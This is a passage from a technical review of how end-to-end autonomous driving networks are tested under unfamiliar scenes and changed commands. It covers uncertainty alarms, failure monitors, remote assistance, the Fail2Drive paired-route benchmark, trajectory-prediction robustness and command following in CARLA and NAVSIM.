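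The example also shows a weakness in the alarm, because the method checks the variance of only the chosen path. With a threshold of 5, the averaging planner would raise the alarm and the pessimistic planner would not, although both are at the same unfamiliar junction. The lack of an alarm is fine if the chosen path is safe. But all the networks learned from drives in the same town, and if they share a mistake, the variance will be low even though the path is wrong.

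### Arrivals improved more clearly than safety

The optimistic version is a useful control because it has the same kind of ensemble and differs only in which rating it uses. It completed 6% of roundabout drives, compared with 42% for the pessimistic version. This is good evidence that being cautious when the networks disagree helped, and that adding networks alone did not.

The roundabout figures, however, come from only five routes. The paper labels its errors as standard errors, but they look like the spread between repeated runs, because ten runs give exactly 42 ± 6.32 if nine complete two of the five routes and one completes three. A small error here means that the car performed about the same in each run on these five routes, and is little evidence of how it would perform on other roundabouts. On odd-angled turns, the pessimistic version leads DIM by 13 points, which is less than its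 own printed error.

On hills, infractions per kilometre fell from 6.87 for DIM to 1.83 for the pessimistic version and 0.26 for the averaging version. On odd-angled turns, the rate fell from 5.56 for DIM to 4.91 for the pessimistic version but rose to 7.86 for the averaging version, with errors of 3.6 to 5.7 on these three figures. The teacher had the lowest rate on those turns, 3.68, but completed only 3% of its drives.

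The table and the text disagree about the unit of these figures. The table multiplies them by one thousandth, so 0.26 would mean one infraction in about 3,800 km, while the text gives 0.26 per kilometre, or one in about 4 km. The text is almost certainly right. The pessimistic version drove an average of 102 metres on the odd-angled turns, so its 70 drives total about 7 km, and a single infraction over that distance is already 0.14 per kilometre. The table's factor would be correct for infractions per metre.

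Filos and colleagues also tested the planner on recorded drives. In Boston its average displacement error was 3.29 metres, compared with 3.64 metres for DIM, but they could not guarantee that those scenes were unfamiliar.

### Detection, recovery and adaptation

CARNOVEL adds three scores for how well a system copes with novelty. The detection score is the correlation between a system's uncertainty and its infractions, measured over four-second windows. The recovery score is the percentage of manoeuvres a system completes in new scenes where methods that ignore uncertainty fail. This definition favours the new method, because a planner that ignores uncertainty should score zero. The adaptation score is the gain in success rate as the car receives more expert demonstrations along the way.

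To test detection, the researchers collected 50 scenes per method that ended in a crash and looked at the uncertainty four seconds earlier. They found that the variance between networks was a useful warning and that DIM's single rating was not. Four seconds is ample time to brake, since a car at 30 miles per hour covers about 54 metres in that time, roughly four times the distance it needs to stop when braking hard on a dry road. A set of crashes can reveal missed warnings, but counting false alarms also requires drives on which nothing went wrong. For the adaptive version of the method, the researchers set the alarm threshold by the share of missed warnings they would accept, which does not limit the number of false alarms.

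In that adaptive version, when an alarm goes off, the car asks an expert for a path, follows it and retrains on it during the drive. The car succeeded more often on the hardest tasks as demonstrations accumulated. The expert was CARLA's autopilot, which is always available and responds at once. The researchers acknowledge that the method learns slowly from each example and may forget what it knew before.

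An expert who takes over too late may not be able to prevent a crash. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), which trains driving networks on the moments before a takeover, tested whether a rule-based expert called PDM-Lite could still rescue a car about to crash. From positions in the last 20 frames before a collision, about one second at CARLA's usual frame rate, 45% of the expert's plans still led to a predicted collision. From the last 40 frames, 28% did.

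### Unfamiliar scenes and imminent failures

The simplest alarms compare the camera image with images from training. Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, propose handing control to a person when the colour histograms of the two images overlap by 0.40 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. They treat a brightness change of 40 levels out of 255 as safe for their steering network and a change of 80 as unsafe. For the 20 image pairs they print, the rule flags all 40 unsafe changes but also 15 of the 40 safe ones. The rule would probably miss a roundabout in ordinary daylight, because its colours are much like those of any other junction.

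Models trained on much broader collections of images can judge what a scene means. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) compares a numerical summary of the camera image with summaries of familiar scenes. In simulated scenes, its best version performed about as well as the much larger GPT-4o. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) tested 33 vision-language models on road scenes in which the arrangement of objects is unsafe. Checking each scene layer by layer raised the models' recall, the share of abnormal scenes they found, by 18.5 percentage points, though recall does not account for false alarms. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of language-based driving, found such detectors "entirely absent" from current evaluations of driving models.

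Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar places would miss failures at familiar ones. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) studied a driving model that detects a hazard but does not slow down for it. The model's planned path ran into the obstacle in 58% of scenes at places it had seen before and in 65% at new places.

In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) predict failures directly. They left three driving networks unchanged and trained a small monitor on their internal representations of other road users, the car's own motion and the map. The monitor's score should rise when a collision, a missed red light or stop sign, or a departure from the route will follow within two seconds. With the alarm set to flag at most 5% of uneventful frames on the 44 test routes, the monitor warned of 50%, 73% and 71% of failures for the three networks. The average warning time was 0.7 to 1.2 seconds counting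 each miss as zero, which works out to 1.4 to 1.7 seconds for the failures it caught. That is enough time for automatic braking at city speeds, but hardly enough for a person who has to take in the scene first.

Those results overstate the monitor's performance, because the researchers chose the alarm thresholds on the test routes. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand on other routes, the monitor caught 44% of failures for one of the networks, while a simpler check of whether the car's recent plans were consistent caught 60%. The monitor still worked reasonably well in new places. With the same fixed thresholds, it caught 69% to 72% of failures on 220 new routes and 50% to 68% on 20 routes from the CARLA Leaderboard.

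A false alarm on 5% of frames adds up to three seconds in every minute. If a car on real roads failed once in 10,000 km and averaged 30 km/h, it would spend about 17 hours under false alarms between failures. If each alarm lasted two seconds, that would be 30,000 false alarms for every failure, and the monitor would still miss between a quarter and half of the failures. Stopping at every alarm would make sense only if a failure did at least 40,000 times as much harm as a needless stop. Easing off the accelerator does far less harm than stopping, so a weak alarm could still justify it.

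### Braking when the plans disagree

*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) tested a mild response of this kind in CARLA. The network proposes 128 paths for the next two seconds, and the car brakes while the speeds in those paths differ by more than a set amount. In two towns the network had not trained in, the rule reduced collisions with vehicles from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometre and raised the driving score from 76.4 to 78.1, though the gain in score was smaller than the spread between runs. Timeouts rose from 0.04 to 0.07. Driving slower everywhere raised the score by a similar amount but led to more timeouts, which suggests that the rule tends to brake at useful moments.

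In heavier traffic, collisions fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but timeouts rose from 0.16 to 0.20 and the driving score fell from 62.6 to 61.9.

Wintel and colleagues then inspected the 100 most uncertain moments in one set of drives. Seven involved a collision, and nine more involved other unsafe driving, such as cutting into traffic. In 17, they could see no reason for the uncertainty. Other road users were involved in 83, which points to a limit of the measure, because the plans may disagree either when the road is strange or when nobody could predict what the driver ahead will do. More training might remove the first kind of uncertainty but not the second.

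### Stopping and asking for help

Current networks seldom stop on their own when a scene is new to them. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that they usually keep following the lane. Designers can add a separate check, as in *AutoAgent0* (2026), which tests each proposed path against safety criteria and switches to a recovery planner when none passes. Guan and colleagues warn that such filters can hide a planner's weaknesses or leave the car deadlocked, and that emergency braking adds a risk of rear-end collisions if it triggers too often. They also point out that uncertainty estimates can be poorly calibrated when conditions differ from the training data, so a threshold tuned on familiar roads may be wrong on unfamiliar ones.

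According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), once a driverless car enters a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over and stopping, a qualified person elsewhere must find out why it stopped and either return it to traffic or arrange its removal. That person relies mainly on the car's own sensors, so a blocked or misleading sensor can hamper both the car and the person.

Where a car stops also matters. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reviews incidents in which stopping caused trouble. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over as a safety measure and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes software that looks for a better place to stop and plans a fallback path that avoids hazards in the scene. An earlier method steered towards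 a spot chosen in advance without checking that the way there was safe.

If a car can wait safely, requesting help from a person is often better than guessing, but many cars may request help at once. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the driverless taxi company's account of the outage, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The cars treat these signals as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a person, and the surge in requests created a backlog that delayed cars and added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. A commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, noted that some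 stopped cars were blocking one another, so a remote worker handling each car separately might not have been able to clear them.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026). If a tenth of the fleet needed help in the same minute, each worker would face four or five requests, and a queue could form.

After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars information about outages so that they would cross junctions where the traffic lights were out "more decisively". This should reduce needless waits, but it also removes some checks that might have caught a mistake. Outsiders cannot judge whether the change was worthwhile without knowing how often the cars request a check and how often the remote worker overrules them. When Senator Markey's office asked seven American operators in 2026 how often remote workers step in,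 all seven refused to say.

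## Paired tests that change one thing, including the layout of a construction site

Fail2Drive avoids the main weakness of tests in a new town, which change the layout, scenery and traffic all at once. Gerstenecker and colleagues built it from 100 pairs of routes in Town 13, a 100-square-kilometre CARLA map with residential, industrial and rural roads. One route in each pair uses a standard CARLA scene of the kind the driving systems trained on. The other keeps the same road, starting positions and traffic but makes one change. These changes fall into 17 new classes, grouped into four categories.

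- **Braking for something unfamiliar (five classes).** An animal crosses the road instead of a pedestrian, snow or stickers hide part of a stop sign, the car ahead brakes without brake lights, an ordinary car takes priority where CARLA normally has an emergency vehicle, or a pedestrian steps out from behind an unusual object.
- **Steering around something unfamiliar (three classes).** A parked car stands at an odd angle, a construction site has parts missing or replaced, or new objects obstruct the lane.
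- **Behaviour that training rarely shows (four classes).** Vehicles or hay bales block the whole road, a wall stands across it, pedestrians walk along the lane, or a pedestrian crosses while the car is passing a construction site.
- **Ignoring something irrelevant (five classes).** A construction site lies to the right of the car's path or in the opposite lane, a poster shows a child or a red light, objects stand where the car can pass without leaving its lane, or a crowd waits on the sidewalk.

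Paired tests narrow down the possible causes of a failure. Suppose a car gets past a standard construction site but hits the same site when its warning sign is removed. Both runs had the same bends and oncoming traffic, so these cannot explain the different result. Chance could still explain it, so the researchers ran every route three times with different random seeds.

The pairs make two kinds of comparison. In eight classes, the changed route replaces a familiar object with an unfamiliar one, and in the other nine it adds something that the familiar route lacks. For example, a fully blocked road is paired with an open road, so a lower score on the blocked road reflects both the unfamiliar scene and the difficulty of having to stop.

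### Success on familiar and changed routes

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned systems and one set of hand-written rules. Unlike interPlan, an earlier benchmark for planners, Fail2Drive supplies camera and lidar data, so it can test complete driving systems.

| System | Input | Success, familiar | Success, changed | Relative change | Driving score, familiar → changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
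| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% | 24.7 → 24.5 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% | 47.5 → 44.0 |
| Orion | Six cameras, with a language model | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% | 53.0 → 51.2 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% | 74.1 → 67.1 |
| SimLingo | One camera, with a vision-language model | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% | 82.6 → 71.7 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% | 83.3 → 75.4 |
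| PlanT 2.0 | True positions of objects | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% | 87.8 → 73.3 |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | The simulator's internal data | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% | 95.6 → 94.0 |

The seven learned systems lost 22.8% of their success rate on average. SimLingo's gap works out as follows:

absolute fall = 79.3 − 55.0 = 24.3 percentage points

relative change = 100 × (55.0 − 79.3) / 79.3 = −30.6%

Three runs of 100 routes make 300 drives in each condition. SimLingo succeeded in about 238 drives on familiar routes and 165 on changed ones, so its failures more than doubled, from about 62 to 135. UniAD's success rate fell by only 8.7 percentage points, about a third of SimLingo's drop, but it started so low that this was a relative fall of 24.0%. On the changed routes, SimLingo still succeeded twice as often as UniAD.

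PlanT 2.0 had the largest relative fall even though it received the exact position of everything from the simulator, so poor vision cannot explain its failures. The same is true of the teacher network's failures on CARNOVEL's roundabouts.

The rule-based expert completed 95.3% of the changed routes, which shows that nearly all of them are solvable. The researchers had extended its rules to cover the new scenes, so its small gap is not evidence that rules generalize better than networks.

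To compare categories, they combined the driving score D and the success rate S into a harmonic mean:

H = 2 × D × S / (D + S)

The next table gives H on the changed routes for the four systems that did well on familiar ones, with the relative change from the familiar routes in brackets.

| Category | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring something irrelevant | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 82.9 (−13.7%) | −4.4% |
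| Braking for something unfamiliar | 70.9 (−5.6%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) | 77.0 (−7.8%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) | −7.2% |
| Steering around something unfamiliar | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) | −33.6% |
| Rarely shown behaviour | 42.6 (−46.6%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) | 47.2 (−43.9%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) | −53.6% |

### Construction sites with parts missing or out of place

CARLA's standard construction site has a large warning sign and traffic cones. A network that trains on it might learn to change lanes in response to the obstruction or in response to the sign. The sign would be a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the right action in training but is not the reason for it. Both kinds of network drive identically until someone changes the site.

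When the researchers removed the main warning sign, TransFuser++'s combined score fell from 33.2 to 0, while SimLingo's fell from 75.7 to 56.1. When they removed the cones and left the sign in place, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0.

PlanT's zero is more convincing than TransFuser++'s. TransFuser++ may have noticed the site too late, because removing a large sign leaves less for a camera or lidar to detect from a distance. It also did badly at the standard site, which is not unusual. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) found that most planners still struggle even with CARLA's standard construction and accident scenes. PlanT received the exact position of the sign in its lane and had handled the standard site perfectly. Gerstenecker and colleagues think TransFuser++ had learned the lidar pattern of CARLA's construction site, because SimLingo, which has no lidar, kept most of its score. That is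 plausible, but SimLingo and TransFuser++ differ in many other ways.

These figures also come from very few routes. The success rates in *RoG-DAgger* are multiples of 20% for fourteen classes and of 10% for the other three, which fits five pairs in each of the fourteen and ten in each of the three, or 100 pairs in total. The altered construction sites are one of the five-pair classes, and those five pairs cover several alterations. PlanT's fall from 100 to 0 may therefore come from only one or two pairs.

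In the reverse test, the researchers placed construction equipment where it did not obstruct the car. When a site stood to the right of the car's path, SimLingo slowed and prepared to move left, but then usually drove on. PlanT made a full evasive manoeuvre, as if the site were in its lane. It also swerved for a single mailbox on the centre line, about where a cone would be at a standard site.

PlanT swerved when its lane was clear and drove on when the site obstructed the lane, as expected if it relied on a shortcut based on cones. The two tests together are much stronger evidence of this than either alone, because an overcautious system would swerve in both and an inattentive one would swerve in neither.

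SimLingo seems to have learned a shortcut, which is to pass construction sites on the left. *RoG-DAgger* describes a construction site with free space on its right and traffic approaching on its left. SimLingo tended to steer left, towards the traffic, and could then hit the warning sign in a late attempt to get out of the way. In its training data, construction sites were mostly on the right side of the road, so passing on the left was usually correct.

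When the road is fully blocked, the car must instead stop and wait 60 seconds for the simulator to remove the obstacle. PlanT's combined score was 69.5% lower than on the open road. TransFuser++ had the smallest drop, 26.7%, but still did not stop reliably. In one case it correctly detected the vehicle in its way but planned to continue at full speed.

With a wall across the road, the scores of all four systems fell from about 100 to 0. Four of the five walls carried a photograph of a road, and SimLingo sometimes planned a path into the picture. The systems also failed at the fifth wall, which was plain brick, so the photographs don't fully explain the failures. TransFuser++ hit the walls even though a printed picture does not affect its lidar.

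The four systems' combined scores also fell, to between 11 and 23, when smaller new objects obstructed only the car's lane. Lidar images from TransFuser++ show one such obstacle clearly, but the network detected no object there. Many of the objects came from the same source as CARLA's standard ones, so an unfamiliar graphics style is unlikely to be the main cause. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that these systems do not reason directly about which parts of the road are free.

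### Ignoring an object and responding to one

Ignoring irrelevant objects was easier because the car only has to keep following its lane, which these networks do by default. A car that detected no objects would pass most of these tests but crash into any wall in its path. A high score for ignoring a construction site in the next lane therefore doesn't show that a system recognized the site as harmless, unless it also responds to sites that are in its way.

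Braking falls in between. CARLA's training scenes include many reasons to brake for something ahead, and some of what models learn from them carries over to new objects. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ responded correctly more often to deer and zebras, whose upright build and visible legs look more like a pedestrian's, than to pigs and crocodiles. Waiting at a closed road is harder because the standard scenes contain only obstacles that a car can pass.

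A system can score lower in these tests without driving more dangerously. When stop signs were partly hidden, SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of routes. It still detected the signs but stopped further from the line than CARLA's rule accepts.

Training a car to stop for new obstacles can also make it stop when it should not. The *RoG-DAgger* team retrained SimLingo on about 51,000 samples, many from moments just before or after its own mistakes on other CARLA routes. Its combined score for rarely shown behaviour rose from 31.2 to 62.0, and it completed four of the five blocked-road routes, though no training route had a fully blocked road. Its score for ignoring irrelevant objects fell from 86.8 to 80.7. The researchers suspect that it had become too cautious near irregular construction sites and ran out of time. It completed three of the five routes with a site to the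 right of its path, but all five when the site was absent. It completed two of the five altered construction sites, compared with all five standard ones, and it hit most of the walls.

### Systems published later in 2026

By late 2026, newer systems succeeded more often on the changed routes, but the relative gap had narrowed substantially only for those that add a separate layer of checks and rules to the driving network. The figures below come from *RoG-DAgger*, *AutoAgent0* and *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

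| System | Success, familiar | Success, changed | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo retrained with RoG-DAgger | 80.3% | 63.0% | −21.5% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | −17.5% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | −24.2% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 74.0% | 52.7% | −28.8% |
| SparseDriveV2 with AutoAgent0 | 85.7% | 81.0% | −5.5% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | −21.1% |
| BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 | 95.3% | 85.3% | −10.5% |
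| BridgeDrive with ROSE-Drive | 99% | 94% | −5.1% |
| SimLingo with ROSE-Drive | 95% | 89% | −6.3% |

The networks on their own lost between 17.5% and 28.8%, about as much as the original seven. BridgeDrive scored 75% on changed routes, well above TransFuser++'s 61.1%, but it also did better on familiar routes.

When no planned path passes its safety check, AutoAgent0 uses a large vision-language model to choose a recovery manoeuvre, such as reversing or steering around the obstacle. In tests with SparseDriveV2, adding only the safety check cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route but lowered the average success rate from 63.4% to 60.0%, because the car often stopped and did not start again. The complete system, including recovery, succeeded on 83.4% of routes, with 0.145 collisions per route.

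The system's main weakness is still tight spaces. When the car has to squeeze around an obstacle, in many of the cases where it avoids a collision it stops and never moves again, which would be a serious limitation in a narrow work zone. The vision-language model also takes seconds to choose a manoeuvre. This is acceptable once the car has stopped, but too slow when it is approaching an obstacle at speed.

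ROSE-Drive divides the work more finely, using a small vision-language model to identify a task, such as merging or passing an obstacle, and hand-written planners to calculate a safe path or speed for it. The original network can keep steering while a planner controls the speed. Both added layers also use lidar data, even when the driving network they supervise has only cameras, so some of the improvement may come from better sensing.

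ROSE-Drive's best scores don't cleanly test how it handles unfamiliar situations, because they came after it had been adjusted using Fail2Drive routes. Fail2Drive forbids training or fine-tuning on its routes, scenes or new objects. Huang and colleagues left the networks' weights unchanged but used 68 of the 200 routes to revise the surrounding rules and check the results. SimLingo alone averaged 67.2% across familiar and changed routes. With ROSE-Drive, it averaged 80.0% before the revisions and 92.0% after them. The gain before the revisions, about half the total, is much better evidence that the system copes with new situations.

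ROSE-Drive raised the success rate of another network, AutoMoT, from 68.9% to 94.7% on the 132 routes that the researchers had kept out of the revisions. These routes were already easier for AutoMoT than the 68 used in the revisions, which deliberately included difficult routes. The held-out routes also belong to the same benchmark, so they may contain the same kinds of change.

### Short routes in one simulator

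Fail2Drive's routes are short and usually contain one unusual event. This makes the cause of a failure easier to find, but the results are weak evidence of how a car would handle a whole journey. If a car handled 94% of such events and its failures were independent, it would get through ten in a row only 54% of the time. On Longest6, a set of CARLA routes about ten times as long as Bench2Drive's, SimLingo completes 70% of the distance and has a driving score of 22, compared with 85 on Bench2Drive. Part of that drop occurs because penalties accumulate over a longer route.

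The blocked-road test also leaves out navigation. In the simulator the obstacle disappears after a minute, while a real street may stay closed for weeks. A car that waits correctly would pass Fail2Drive, but on the real street it would have to turn round or find a detour to reach its destination.

All the routes are in one town of one simulator, CARLA, which has simplified graphics. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is a necessary first step but not enough for real roads. Calling it necessary is too strong for cars developed on real images, which might fail in CARLA only because its pictures look artificial.

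However, failures of this kind do occur outside CARLA. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* used 24 street scenes in AlpaSim, a simulator that can rebuild scenes from real recordings, and compared each scene with a copy that had a stationary vehicle in the car's path. With the vehicle added, front collisions rose from about one in four drives to four in five. The car had driven 18 of the original scenes without a collision, but it crashed in 13 of those once the vehicle was added. Repeating the original scenes produced no comparable rise, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The study tested a different driving model from those in Fail2Drive, and it also compared an obstacle with an open road.

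Targeted training can reduce the problem in real images too. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) trained driving models on scenes edited to include hazards. In real scenes, this cut the average speed at which the planned path reached the obstacle from 21.4 to 14.3 km/h. The models also planned to slow down for animals, although the added training data contained none. No car drove these planned paths, and a car reaching the obstacle at 14.3 km/h would still hit it.

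### Robustness in predicting where road users will go

Paired scenes are hard to create from recordings of real traffic because nobody can repeat the same moment with one thing changed. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) instead divides existing recordings so that the test scenes differ from the training scenes in a chosen way. The paper studies trajectory prediction software, which forecasts how road users will move. A planner needs these forecasts to choose a path.

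The researchers divided about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in three ways, each time keeping about 15% for testing. The first test set contained the scenes with the most road users that were irrelevant to the car's decision, and the researchers removed those road users before testing. The second contained the scenes with the highest safety-relevance scores, such as those in which several vehicles crossed the car's intended path. The third contained scenes with road layouts unlike the rest. A fourth, random division served as a control.

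For each error measure m, the score compares the model with a reference:

ρ = m(reference) / m(model)

score = average over the measures of √(ρ_seen × ρ_unseen)

"Seen" means scenes like those in training, and "unseen" means the test set. A score above 1 means the model had smaller errors than the reference. For the quality score, the reference is a naive predictor that uses only the car's own past movement, not the map or other road users. For the stability score, it is a copy of the model trained and tested on the random division.

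Wayformer, one of the four main models, shows how the calculation works. On the road-layout division, its final displacement error was 2.717 metres in seen scenes and 2.934 in unseen ones. The naive predictor's errors were 8.042 and 7.676 metres, and Wayformer's own errors on the random division were 2.306 and 2.327. For this measure:

quality = √((8.042 / 2.717) × (7.676 / 2.934)) = 2.78

stability = √((2.306 / 2.717) × (2.327 / 2.934)) = 0.82

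Wayformer was therefore far more accurate than the naive predictor but less accurate than it was on the random division. The next table shows each model's published scores, averaged across the three changed divisions.

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive predictor | 1.00 | 1.03 |

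The two rankings are nearly opposite. The naive predictor is the most stable because it uses so little information that changes in the scene hardly affect it. A stability score above 1 may reflect easier scenes rather than a robust model, because the unusual road layouts were mostly long, straight corridors, where it is easier to extrapolate a car's past movement. A test on matched pairs could separate these two explanations.

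The overall scores can also hide differences in safety. The collision measure is the share of scenes in which a predicted path came within 0.25 metres of another road user's actual path. AutoBot had the worst stability, and its collision measure rose by 45% in the safety-relevant scenes, but only to 3.2%, compared with 6.6% for Wayformer and 5.3% for the naive predictor. Wayformer had the best quality score despite doing worse than the naive predictor on collisions, because its displacement errors were much smaller.

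Navarro and colleagues consider the choice of reference model an open problem. A constant-speed predictor is easy to understand but performs so poorly that comparisons with it are less informative. A simple learned model is a stronger reference, but its scores are harder to interpret. The choice can also change which model ranks first, because a reference especially bad at one measure gives that measure more weight. In the safety-relevant scenes, Wayformer has a quality score of 3.3 and AutoBot 2.3. If the reference had the same displacement errors but six times the collision rate, AutoBot would lead by 4.2 to 4.1, with no change in either model's predictions.

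## Tests that change the destination or the route

Fail2Drive changes the obstacles on a fixed route, while other tests keep the scene fixed and change where the car is supposed to go. The results depend on whether the route planner passes the destination to the driving network as turn commands or as target points on the map. Some newer networks also accept instructions in ordinary language, which can come directly from a passenger.

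### Turn commands

A network that only imitates a human driver cannot tell from the camera image which way to turn at a junction. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, solved this by recording the driver's intention. During two hours of driving in a CARLA town, the driver pressed a button before each junction to log one of four commands: follow the road, turn left, go straight or turn right. The result was CIL, the network that later studies used as a baseline. In its best version, each command c selects its own final layers:

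action = A_c( J(image, speed) )

J is the part of the network that all commands share, and A_c is the part trained only on examples with command c. A simpler version took the command as one more input, so the network could ignore it. The researchers tested both versions on 50 trips of at least 1 km in each of two towns.

| What the network receives | Success, familiar town | Success, new town | Km between infractions, familiar town | Km between infractions, new town |
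|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image and speed only | 20% | 26% | 5.76 | 0.89 |
| Also the direction of the goal | 24% | 30% | 1.87 | 1.22 |
| Also a command, as an extra input | 78% | 52% | 3.97 | 1.30 |
| Also a command, with separate final layers | 88% | 64% | 2.34 | 1.18 |

Giving the network the direction of the goal barely helped, and the car eventually left the road while trying to take a shortcut to the goal. In the familiar town, the network given no destination drove furthest between infractions because it usually took the simplest way through each junction.

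The researchers also ran the system on a one-fifth-scale truck in a residential area, over a route with 14 junctions. The truck missed no turns with separate final layers and 11% of turns with the command as an extra input.

### Target points

A turn command doesn't specify where the lane is or which lane the car should be in before the turn. Many later CARLA systems therefore receive target points, which are map positions in the centre of the lane. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger trained the TransFuser network once with each kind of input and tested it in two unfamiliar towns. With target points about 30 metres apart, it completed 84% of the route's length and never strayed from it, compared with 56% and 0.86 deviations per kilometre with commands.

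The advantage came largely from a shortcut. The expert driver in the training data always passes through the target points, so the network learns to steer towards the nearest one. When the researchers forced a car out of its lane, steering towards the target point brought it back. But when the next point lay beyond a bend, TransFuser and another network, TCP, cut the corner and planned a path into the oncoming lane.

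A car that relies on target points therefore depends on an accurate map, even if its designers describe it as driving without one. If a construction crew moves a lane and the route planner's map isn't updated, the next target point may lie behind the cones, and the car would probably steer towards it.

TransFuser averaged its features over the whole scene before planning, which discarded information about where things were. When Jaeger and colleagues preserved that information, route completion rose to 93% and collisions with static objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from shifted and rotated cameras cut these collisions further, to 0.10 per kilometre.

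It is less clear whether networks still need target points. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports similar success rates on Bench2Drive when its network received target points (67.3%) and when it received commands (65.8%). Bench2Drive routes are only about 150 metres long, so steering errors have little time to build up. *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that networks given only commands lose track of their target and that the errors accumulate. Its network, which receives a deliberately noisy version of the route, had more than twice UniAD's success rate, but the two networks also differ in other ways.

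### Instructions in words

If every training instruction describes what the expert did, a network can work out the action from the image and ignore the words. Renz and colleagues therefore simulated several alternative futures for each recorded moment, such as changing lanes, speeding up or driving at a traffic cone, and paired each with an instruction. Their test, called Action Dreaming, can safely include dangerous instructions because it is open-loop, meaning the network's actions are not carried out.

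SimLingo followed 73% of the test instructions. A version trained only on CARLA's standard commands followed about 25%, based on the average of its five printed results, although the paper's text gives 28%. That version followed 3% of the lane-change instructions.

These gains did not carry over to driving. In *SafeDriveVLA*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a closed-loop test of 210 CARLA routes with no traffic and every light green, so neither would keep the car from following an instruction. SimLingo followed 83% of lane-change instructions in the open-loop test but completed none in this one. The table gives the percentage of instructions each system carried out, and the last column also includes instructions to follow the road.

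| System | Input | Left turn | Right turn | Straight on | Lane change left | Lane change right | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | Command | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.1 | 60.6 | 58.6 | 87.8 |
| SimLingo | Command | 100.0 | 92.2 | 84.7 | 15.2 | 6.9 | 73.6 |
| SimLingo | Language | 83.6 | 80.4 | 45.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.4 |
| SafeDriveVLA | Language | 92.7 | 90.2 | 84.7 | 63.6 | 72.4 | 83.0 |

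SimLingo missed most lane changes even when it received a plain command, so language was only part of its problem. SafeDriveVLA, the researchers' own system, changed lanes far more reliably but was worse at keeping to an instructed speed. Its average error was 4.28 metres per second, compared with 1.44 for SimLingo.

*ICR-Drive* (2026) ran two language-driven systems on identical CARLA routes and found that seemingly minor rewording of the instructions could also change how a drive ended and how safe it was.

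### A different command at the same junction

In ordinary tests on recordings, a network can score well by guessing the human driver's turn from the scene, even if it ignores the command. Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, took 1,512 junctions from the NAVSIM recordings and gave each network every direction the road allowed, or 3,531 commands in total. A network followed a command if its four-second path ended on a lane of the commanded route. The summary score is

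controllability = average over commands of (followed × driving quality)

where "followed" is 1 or 0 and driving quality is NAVSIM's overall score.

Hydra-MDP had a driving quality of 91.4 but did not follow just over 30% of the commands. That figure understates the problem, because the commands include the turn the human driver made at each junction. If Hydra-MDP followed all 1,512 of those, it failed to follow more than half of the others.

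Training on the alternative commands made every network follow more commands but lowered driving quality. TransFuser's rate of following commands rose from 67.5% to 81.5%, while its quality score fell from 83.4 to 72.6. NaviHydra, which Wu and colleagues designed for this task, improved from 73.9% to 87.6% and lost only 3.4 points of quality. The researchers attribute the losses to turning being harder than driving straight.

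A good driver doesn't follow every new command immediately. *PlanContext* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorted 9,561 command changes in the NAVSIM recordings by the right response and tested 23 networks on them. A network succeeded only if it behaved correctly before and after the change, stayed on the permitted part of the road and met NAVSIM's safety criteria. The test used a simpler rule when a sideways manoeuvre was already under way.

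| Situation when the command changes | Right response | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| The new route is reachable within 2 seconds | Follow it | 10.0% |
| The new route is reachable in 4.5 to 8 seconds | Wait | 62.9% |
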